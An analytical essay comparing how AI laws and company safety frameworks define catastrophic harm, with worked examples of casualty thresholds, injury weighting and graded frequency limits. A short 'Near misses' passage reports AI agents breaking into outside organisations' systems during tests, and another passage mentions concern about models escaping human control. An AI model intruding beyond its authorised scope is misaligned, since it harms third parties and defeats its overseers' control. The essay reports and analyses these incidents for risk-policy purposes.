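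The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

Two companies' policies predate these laws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, tying levels of capability to the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, which became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since 8 July 2026.

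OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out its own approach to the most serious risks in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the California law and the EU code. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation.

| Document | Date | Harm | Yearly probability in the definition? |
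|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Enacted 29 September 2025 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Amended 27 March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | No |
| EU Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | No fixed number of casualties; each company sets its own acceptance criteria | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 15 April 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No |
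| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 8 July 2026 | No number; the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | No |

Anthropic deliberately leaves the legal definitions out of its policy and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. The policy comes closest to specifying an amount of harm in a footnote on new chemical and biological weapons, which refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. That comparison covers deaths, illness and economic loss, with no relative weights.

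### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

SB 53 requires a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a plan that describes its safeguards and its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The figure of 50 people determines which risks the plan must cover. The company decides how much of each risk to accept, and the law doesn't forbid it from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

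The EU code works in a similar way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company must define risk tiers in advance, based on measurable model capabilities, and say which levels it will accept. It is supposed to release a model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. Because the company sets these criteria beforehand, it can't quietly relax them when a release is due. But two companies can still choose different criteria, as if each chemical works drew its own three lines on HSE's map before anyone applied to build.

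According to OpenAI's compliance document, the company considers the scale and probability of the harm that could remain after its safeguards, then decides whether that risk is acceptable. The document gives no figure for scale or probability. HSE, by contrast, publishes its limits as numbers, so a developer can check HSE's advice against them.

The casualty threshold in the California law was negotiated. It was more than 100 people in one analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, and more than 50 in a later one. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. This review will cover how much computing power brings a model under the law, but not the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the casualty threshold.

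### Deaths and injuries count the same

California's and New York's AI laws and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework all count deaths and serious injuries together. This works like a harm threshold, because anyone hurt badly enough counts as one person, whether they live or die.

Suppose a cyberattack breaks the legs of 51 people and kills nobody. If a court accepts a broken leg as a serious injury, the attack is above California's threshold. An attack that kills 50 people and injures nobody is below it, unless it also destroys enough property. With the European rail weight of 0.1 for a serious injury, the first attack would count as 5.1 fatality-equivalents and the second as 50. SB 53's definitions don't include "serious injury", so it is unclear which injuries would count.

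This matters less than it would in a rule that banned models above the threshold. If the definition includes an accident that is less serious than it looks, the company only has to plan for one more risk. How injuries are counted makes no difference for the largest disasters, since a weapon that could start a pandemic would kill far more than 50 people. It can make a difference for attacks that kill a few dozen people or fewer and injure many more.

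People also tend to leave out injuries when they shorten the definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives California's threshold as 50 or more deaths, and OpenAI's compliance document refers to more than 50 fatalities. A nerve gas attack that killed 20 people and left 200 with lasting injuries would meet the law's threshold but not the one in either summary, because the summaries count only deaths. OpenAI probably didn't mean to narrow the law, since it gives its figure only as an example of severe harm and elsewhere refers to catastrophic risks as California defines them.

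The definitions also imply a dollar value for each casualty. In California, $1 billion of property damage has the same effect as about 50 people dead or seriously injured, which works out to $20 million a person. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the figure is $100 million a person. These values are probably an accident of choosing round numbers. Still, any threshold that can be met by either casualties or financial damage equates some number of casualties with some amount of money, much as France's tiers imply weights for different degrees of danger.

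### A threshold for an event

HSE defines the dangerous dose for one person and considers the number of people separately, whereas California's threshold counts the people harmed in an event. California classes any incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as catastrophic, so one with 60 deaths is in the same class as one with 6 million.

Suppose one AI model has a 1% yearly chance of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1% yearly chance of causing one that kills 6 million. Measured by the chance of a catastrophe, the two are equally risky. But in a country of 300 million people, the results are very different:

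| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.6 | 60,000 |
| Average person's yearly risk of death | 0.002 cpm | 200 cpm |

HSE's criterion of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years uses nearly the same number of people as California's law, but it counts only deaths and also sets a frequency. Both models would exceed that limit by a factor of 50, so even this criterion doesn't distinguish between them, although the average person's risk does.

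A measure of risk to individuals has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect how many people die at once. If a third model killed 60,000 people every year in many small accidents, the average person would face the same 200 cpm as with the second model. Many people would think the second model's 1% chance of killing 6 million people at once was worse, because a country might not recover from such a loss.

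California requires the harm to arise from a single incident, which leaves out harm that builds up across incidents. If a model contributed to 100 separate attacks that each killed 40 people, 4,000 people would die, but no attack would reach the threshold. Similarly, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the severe harm would be immediate or irreparable, which excludes damage that is slow and repairable.

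California's definition also depends on what caused the harm, while HSE's dangerous dose applies whatever caused the accident. If a model gave hospitals a wrong drug dose by mistake and 60 patients died, the incident would probably not fit any of the three kinds of conduct in California's definition.

SB 53 does use a threshold for individual harm in its accident reporting rules. If a model escapes control and injures or kills even one person, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The same applies if someone gets hold of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and a death or injury results. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. These reports help people learn from small accidents, but they are required only after somebody is hurt or in immediate danger.

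### Limits on what a model can do

The companies mostly define their working thresholds by a model's capabilities. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to decide which capabilities to watch, then sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model has High biological capability if it can give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of engineering or making a biological threat without human help.

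These levels resemble a limit on how much of a hazardous substance a plant may store. An inspector can check that a tank holds no more than two tonnes before any leak, and a company can test a model before anyone misuses it. Safeguards are like the double walls that make a large tank safer. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it requires them during development too.

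HSE can work backwards from harm to a quantity of a chemical, as it did with propionitrile for a maker of water treatment chemicals. OpenAI also derives its capability levels from an account of the ways severe harm could happen. But it doesn't publish a probability for each step, so outsiders can't check whether the High threshold is set at the right level.

Unlike a storage limit, which also caps the amount of gas that can escape, a capability level doesn't cap the number of casualties. A terrorist with a novice's knowledge and a model rated High might fail completely or might kill thousands. OpenAI associates the Critical biological level with threats that could cause millions of deaths, so its two levels roughly reflect some of the difference in scale that its definition of severe harm leaves out.

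A model's capability is harder to measure than a chemical's weight because a test may miss something the model could do with better tools or instructions. OpenAI therefore treats a one-off result as a minimum, and it has treated models as having crossed a level when it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI first announced that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI based its judgement on what Astra could do, so it didn't need to estimate how many people an attack might hurt.

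The levels may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came near the Critical level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that much of the framework dates from 2023 and that models were approaching or crossing its thresholds.

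Some of the most exact numbers in the company policies measure the speed of AI research. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to let the company make, for several months, a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. In its example, a normal year's improvements are equivalent to nine times as much computing power, so a year at double the rate would be equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. Very fast progress could make other dangers arrive before anyone is ready, but neither number measures how many people might be hurt or how likely that is.

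Where Anthropic discusses likelihood, it uses words rather than numbers. For weapons, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the developer's models. This limits the increase in risk rather than the total, and doesn't specify whether a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% a year would be significant. Anthropic also no longer promises to meet all of its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe.

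### Proposals for numerical limits

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes stating directly how much risk from an AI system would be too much. One of its examples limits how far a system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A regulator could write the same kind of limit using deaths or fatality-equivalents instead of money.

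They thought limits on risk had a sounder basis than capability thresholds but were harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use limits on risk to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. HSE did something similar with propionitrile when it used a limit on harm to derive a quantity that was easier to check.

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed another kind of numerical limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they suggested common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed a set level, and the limits could rise as people came to trust the safeguards. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity,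 which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower values mean better predictions.

A limit on perplexity would be another limit on capability. It wouldn't measure deaths, injuries or financial losses, and if two models had the same perplexity but only one had good safeguards, the other could be much more dangerous. Perplexity may also be a poor measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that values would be hard to compare between laboratories, and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from having a model reason step by step. The values OpenAI has published come from internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

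OpenAI's proposed criteria for the first level focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a model with the right goals could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They want society to decide how far AI should be allowed to go, but leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

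## Which approach suits tolerance criteria for AI?

Schuett, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate for advanced AI. Researchers have borrowed parts of industrial risk assessment for AI, but nobody seems to have tested either the dangerous dose or injury weighting as a criterion for it. The tests, invented events and recommendations below are therefore original reasoning, except where a work is named.

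### Would a dangerous dose work for AI?

HSE's threshold works tolerably well for a toxic gas because four conditions hold. Engineers can calculate the dose, and toxicologists know roughly how much harm it does. The people who receive it suffer similar kinds of harm. And nobody can suffer more than death, so if 200 people receive a dangerous dose, there can't be many more than 200 deaths. The table applies these conditions to three ways AI could hurt people.

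| Condition | Toxic release aided by AI | Cyberattack on a hospital or power grid | Psychological harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable dose | Yes, concentration and time | Partly, hours without service | No agreed measure |
| Known link from dose to harm | Roughly, from animal tests | Depends on patients, weather and backup power | Unknown |
| Similar kinds of harm | Mostly | No | No |
| No harm to one person beyond death | Yes | Yes | Yes |

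If an attacker used an AI model to make or release chlorine, HSE's dangerous dose would still apply, because the gas does the same damage whoever releases it. The likelihood of such an attack is much harder to estimate than that of a tank failure. HSE takes failure rates from records of many similar tanks, but there is no comparable record of attackers who used AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that multiplies the frequency of attempts by the chance of success and the resulting harm. Experts estimate how much AI changes each number.

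Suppose a country of 300 million people has one attempted gas attack every five years, and a successful attack gives 500 people a dangerous dose. An AI model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. The average person's risk of a dangerous dose rises from about 0.003 to 0.01 cpm, which is still a hundredth of HSE's limit for the middle zone. But successful attacks happen about once in 167 years instead of once in 500. If half of the 500 people died, that would be 30 times the frequency in HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 people.

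HSE can rely on individual risk because the danger from a chemical plant is greatest near the plant. An attacker with an AI model could strike anywhere, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits for AI may need to cover harm anywhere in the world. A limit on individual risk would then rarely stop a model unless the possible death toll was enormous, so criteria for AI also need a limit on societal risk.

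For an attack on a hospital or power grid, the nearest equivalent to a dose is the time without service. Investigators can measure this, but it predicts harm poorly. A six-hour power cut could kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home but only spoil their neighbours' food. After an attack on a hospital, investigators also have to estimate how many of the patients who died would have survived if their treatment had not been delayed.

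Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, think cybersecurity is better suited to numerical estimates than most AI risks, because it has established methods and reporting systems and because minor attacks will probably appear before major ones. But Jackson and colleagues report that incident records often don't show what part AI played, and that different sources give very different estimates of the damage. The records may be good enough to estimate how often attacks happen and what they cost, but probably not to set a threshold for bodily harm.

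The dangerous dose suits psychological harm least. Hours of conversation with a chatbot would be a poor measure of dose, because one conversation with a suicidal person could do more harm than a thousand hours of help with homework. People who are already unwell may also talk to a chatbot more, so a link between use and illness wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused the illness. A regulator could instead define the threshold by an outcome, such as psychiatric treatment in hospital. That would help with counting cases afterwards, but it couldn't be used to predict them, as a toxic load can.

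In all three cases, death is the worst or nearly the worst outcome for one person, though some people think severe brain damage is worse. This limits the differences in severity that a threshold for individuals can hide, but the limit doesn't apply to thresholds for events, such as California's.

### Would injury weighting work better?

Injury weighting doesn't depend on a dose, so it could cover a power cut as easily as a gas attack. But it requires a count of the people who suffered each grade of injury. Railways record this, but AI incident databases are much less detailed. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses MIT data on 1,498 incidents, with severity ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, none of them psychological. Each rating describes a whole incident, so an analyst can't tell from it how many people broke bones and how many had bruises.

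Somebody also has to set the exchange rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose six levels of harm, each of which a disaster can reach through deaths, financial damage or lost jobs, among other effects. These are the minimum figures for the lowest three:

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People unemployed for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
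| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 |
| Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 |
| Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 |

At these levels, one death is equivalent to $10 million or about 300 people out of work for a year. Wisakanto and colleagues spaced the levels by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. They then matched the other harms to the deaths. The spacing formula can't determine how many lost jobs are as bad as a death.

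Other scales imply very different rates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, starts its highest level at 1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage, or $100,000 a death. California's law implies a figure 200 times as high, about $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. The comparison is a little unfair, because the survey used its scale only to help experts rate severity. According to MIT FutureTech, when several kinds of harm were possible, experts were supposed to choose the highest level that applied, so they never had to add different kinds of harm together. But a regulator who adopted such a scale as a criterion would also adopt its exchange rates.

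Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable risk levels a political question, which has so far been left to AI companies. The same is true of injury weights. A company whose product causes many minor injuries has an interest in giving them a low weight. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to set limits on risk, and their argument seems at least as strong for setting weights.

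Even with fair weights, adding up harm can hide who suffers it. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The first harms people at random, and the second harms only members of a poor minority. The totals are equal, but most people would object more to the second. Both a weighted total and a threshold for AI would need a separate check for this kind of unfairness.

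### Four invented events

Suppose an AI model could contribute to four disasters. P is a gas attack that kills 60 people. Q is a long power cut in winter that kills 10 people and seriously injures 5,000. R is a gas attack that kills 45 people. S is bad medical advice that gives 200,000 people a painful rash. The table compares California's casualty threshold with injury weighting that counts a serious injury as 0.1 of a death and a minor injury as 0.001.

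| Event | Deaths | Serious injuries | Minor injuries | More than 50 dead or seriously injured? | Fatality-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 60 |
| Q | 10 | 5,000 | 0 | Yes | 510 |
| R | 45 | 0 | 0 | No | 45 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | No | 200 |

The threshold puts P and Q in the same class, although Q harms more than 80 times as many people as P. It excludes both S and R, even though R kills three quarters as many people as P. Counting only deaths would place R slightly below P, and Q well below both.

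Weighting ranks Q as the worst event, and this result is fairly secure. Q is worse than P if a serious injury counts as more than 0.01 of a death, and the British road survey's gamble produced a weight of 0.02 even for an injury that needed only a few days in hospital. The rank of S is much less secure. At a weight of 0.001, the rashes in S count for more than three times as much as the 60 deaths in P, but S falls below P if each rash counts as less than 0.0003 of a death. At the weight of 0.003 that American lorry regulators give a minor injury, S would score 600 and become the worst event.

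This is a serious problem for AI because one model can have so many users. If 100 million people used a chatbot and it gave one in 500 of them a rash, the result would be S. A company could then improve its weighted total more by preventing rashes than by preventing gas attacks. Some people would accept that, since 200,000 painful rashes are a lot of suffering. Anyone who objects to adding injuries to deaths would not, and more data on rashes wouldn't settle the disagreement.

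The levels that Wisakanto and colleagues propose have no category for injuries and would rank the events differently again. By deaths alone, P and R would be "tragic", Q would be "marginal" and S would not reach the lowest level. If treating each serious injury cost $40,000, Q's 5,000 injuries would cost $200 million, which could still raise it to "tragic". Q would then be in the right class, but mainly because of the cost of hospital treatment.

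### Separate limits for each harm

With graded thresholds, a regulator could set a different frequency limit for each kind of harm. Suppose it sets the four limits below, and assessors expect each of the four events once in 2,000 years. Each row shows the combined frequency of all the events that reach its level of harm.

| Harm in one event | Limit | Events that count | Expected frequency | Within the limit? |
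|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more deaths | Once in 5,000 years | P | Once in 2,000 years | No |
| 10 or more deaths | Once in 1,000 years | P, Q and R | Once in 667 years | No |
| 1,000 or more serious injuries | Once in 1,000 years | Q | Once in 2,000 years | Yes |
| 100,000 or more minor injuries | Once in 50 years | S | Once in 2,000 years | Yes |

These limits take account of R, but they don't show that Q is the worst event. If the company prevented P completely, an event with at least 10 deaths would happen once in 1,000 years, and the model would meet every limit even if the company did nothing to reduce the danger from Q.

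The number of limits also matters. Koessler and colleagues describe how American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch. The regulators later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If a regulator divided an AI risk into more categories without lowering the limit for each, it would allow more risk in total.

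The same thing happens when each company gets its own limit. If ten companies could each cause an event like P once in 5,000 years, the country would have one every 500 years on average. Many companies set no absolute limit and measure only how much risk a new model adds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that total risk could then rise without anyone noticing. If each new model were allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten increases would bring the risk to 2.6 times its original level.

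### Estimates that fall just below a threshold

A threshold gives companies a reason to produce estimates just below it. If a company's first estimate for an attack is 55 deaths, changing a few assumptions could reduce it to 50, and the attack would no longer count as a catastrophe in California. Under weighting, the same change would lower the total by only 9%. The company could still argue for lower weights, but a regulator could prevent this by fixing the weights in advance.

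Koessler and colleagues expect limits on risk to encourage artificially low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to judge each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release. This would make it harder for one person to aim for a particular answer. But if five assessors each underestimated the chance of success at their stage by 20%, the final estimate would be about a third of the true figure.

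A threshold is easiest to manipulate if nobody has defined it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers, because the policy referred only to "severe harm". Without a definition, the company can decide after each test whether the possible harm is severe enough to matter.

### Harms without injuries

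AI can also harm people without physically hurting them, for example by exposing their private messages or denying them jobs because of their race. A casualty threshold doesn't count these harms. Weighting can include them, but only if someone decides how many exposed messages are as bad as a death. Ziosi and colleagues note that such different harms may seem impossible to compare on one scale.

*AI Harmonics* (2025) partly avoids this problem. Its method ranks harms by severity without quantifying how much worse one is than another, then measures how concentrated the harm is. A ranking is easier to agree on than a set of weights, but it isn't enough to determine whether S is worse than P, because that depends on how many rashes are as bad as one death.

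For damage to rights or to public information, Caputo and colleagues propose describing a few representative scenarios and basing the levels on how much of each scenario has happened. This would suit graded thresholds, because a regulator could have one set of levels for privacy and another for deaths without connecting them. These levels would be less exact than HSE's limits, but a decimal weight for lost privacy would probably imply more precision than is justified.

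The choice of measure may also change what people will tolerate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the answer could differ significantly if people judged risks by quality of life instead of lives lost. For example, S kills no one, but it makes 200,000 people's lives worse for a while.

### Near misses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations in misconfigured tests. If nobody was hurt, these intrusions score zero on every casualty measure.

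That score correctly counts casualties, but it doesn't show that the models were safe. A chlorine leak that drifts over an empty field also hurts nobody, and HSE would still want to know about it because it helps show how often tanks leak. Intrusions by AI agents can be evidence in the same way. Suppose there were four a year, and one in 100 would have disabled a hospital if the agents had reached a different target. A regulator should then expect a disabled hospital about once in 25 years, even if none has been disabled yet.

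Near misses therefore belong in the estimate of likelihood, and giving them weights would confuse the count of harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small accidents to improve estimates. They also note that a limit can apply to a potentially harmful event, such as a successful cyberattack, rather than to its casualties. A regulator could set such a limit on unauthorised intrusions and enforce it before anyone is hurt.

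### One threshold or one total?

A single threshold is simple, and people can use it without agreeing on exchange rates. It works well as a trigger for duties such as writing a safety plan, but it is too crude to be the only basis for refusing a model.

Injury weighting uses more of the available information and gives a company credit for making any disaster less harmful. Its worst weakness for AI may be how it handles very rare catastrophes. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a billion people adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the true chance is one in a billion, it adds only one expected death. Nobody can currently tell such small chances apart, so a weighted total could depend almost entirely on a guess. A total can also hide one extreme danger among many small ones. *AURA* (2025), which scores the risks of AI agents with a weighted sum, therefore adds an optional measure of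 how concentrated the risk is.

Graded thresholds handle both problems better, because a catastrophe has its own limit and bruises can't affect it. But they are more complex, since a regulator has to set several frequency limits and estimate how often each level of harm will occur, with little evidence for any of them. The limits also don't help in choosing a safeguard once a model meets them all.

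### Thresholds for refusal and weights for safeguards

A fourth design combines the two methods. The regulator refuses any model that breaks one of the graded limits. For models that pass, the company uses injury weighting to compare further safeguards, and adopts those whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the harm they prevent. British nuclear regulation has a similar structure. Koessler and colleagues report that it treats a yearly risk of death above 100 cpm as unacceptable and one below 1 cpm as broadly acceptable, and that operators must reduce risks in between as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE found the same approach increasingly useful for other major industrial risks.

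In the example with four limits, the company would have to prevent P before it could release the model. It could then compare two safeguards, one that would halve the chance of Q and another that would prevent R completely:

Halving Q: 510 × (1/2,000 – 1/4,000) = 0.13 fatality-equivalents a year

Preventing R: 45 × 1/2,000 = 0.02 fatality-equivalents a year

The safeguard against Q is more than five times as valuable. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the safeguard would be worth about $1.3 million a year. It remains the better choice as long as a serious injury counts as more than 0.016 of a death, so the company and the regulator don't have to agree on an exact weight. Under the graded limits alone, the company would have had no reason to adopt this safeguard.

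Counting minor injuries needs more care. Halving the chance of S would prevent 0.05 fatality-equivalents a year, more than preventing R would, but this result depends on the doubtful weight of 0.001 for a minor injury. The company should calculate the totals with and without minor injuries. If the ranking of the safeguards changes, the regulator can see that the decision depends on a moral judgement and make that judgement openly.

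*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses a related combination to sort AI agents by risk. It scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and averages the scores, but also uses the highest score in the final rating. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 averages only 1.17, so the average alone would make it look safe. The framework rates an agent's features, not casualties, so it doesn't show that the combination would work as a tolerance criterion.

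Ziosi and colleagues ask whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Under the fourth design it does, and the best objection is that refusing a model also means losing its benefits. Suppose a medical model would save 500 lives a year but could also cause P once in 1,000 years. The expected death toll from P is 0.06 a year, so refusing the model would seem absurd. One reply is to let ministers overrule the regulator's refusal, provided they publish their reasons, much as councils can overrule HSE's advice. There is a good case for allowing no exceptions for disasters from which a country might never recover.

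The design also depends on frequencies that nobody can yet estimate well. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to address this by combining absolute guarantees against events society would never accept with probability estimates for everything else. For now, regulators could base refusals mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies do. Weights can be useful sooner, because comparing two safeguards against the same attack doesn't require knowing how often the attack will happen. If one safeguard stops half the attempts and the other stops a quarter, the first prevents twice as much harm at any frequency.
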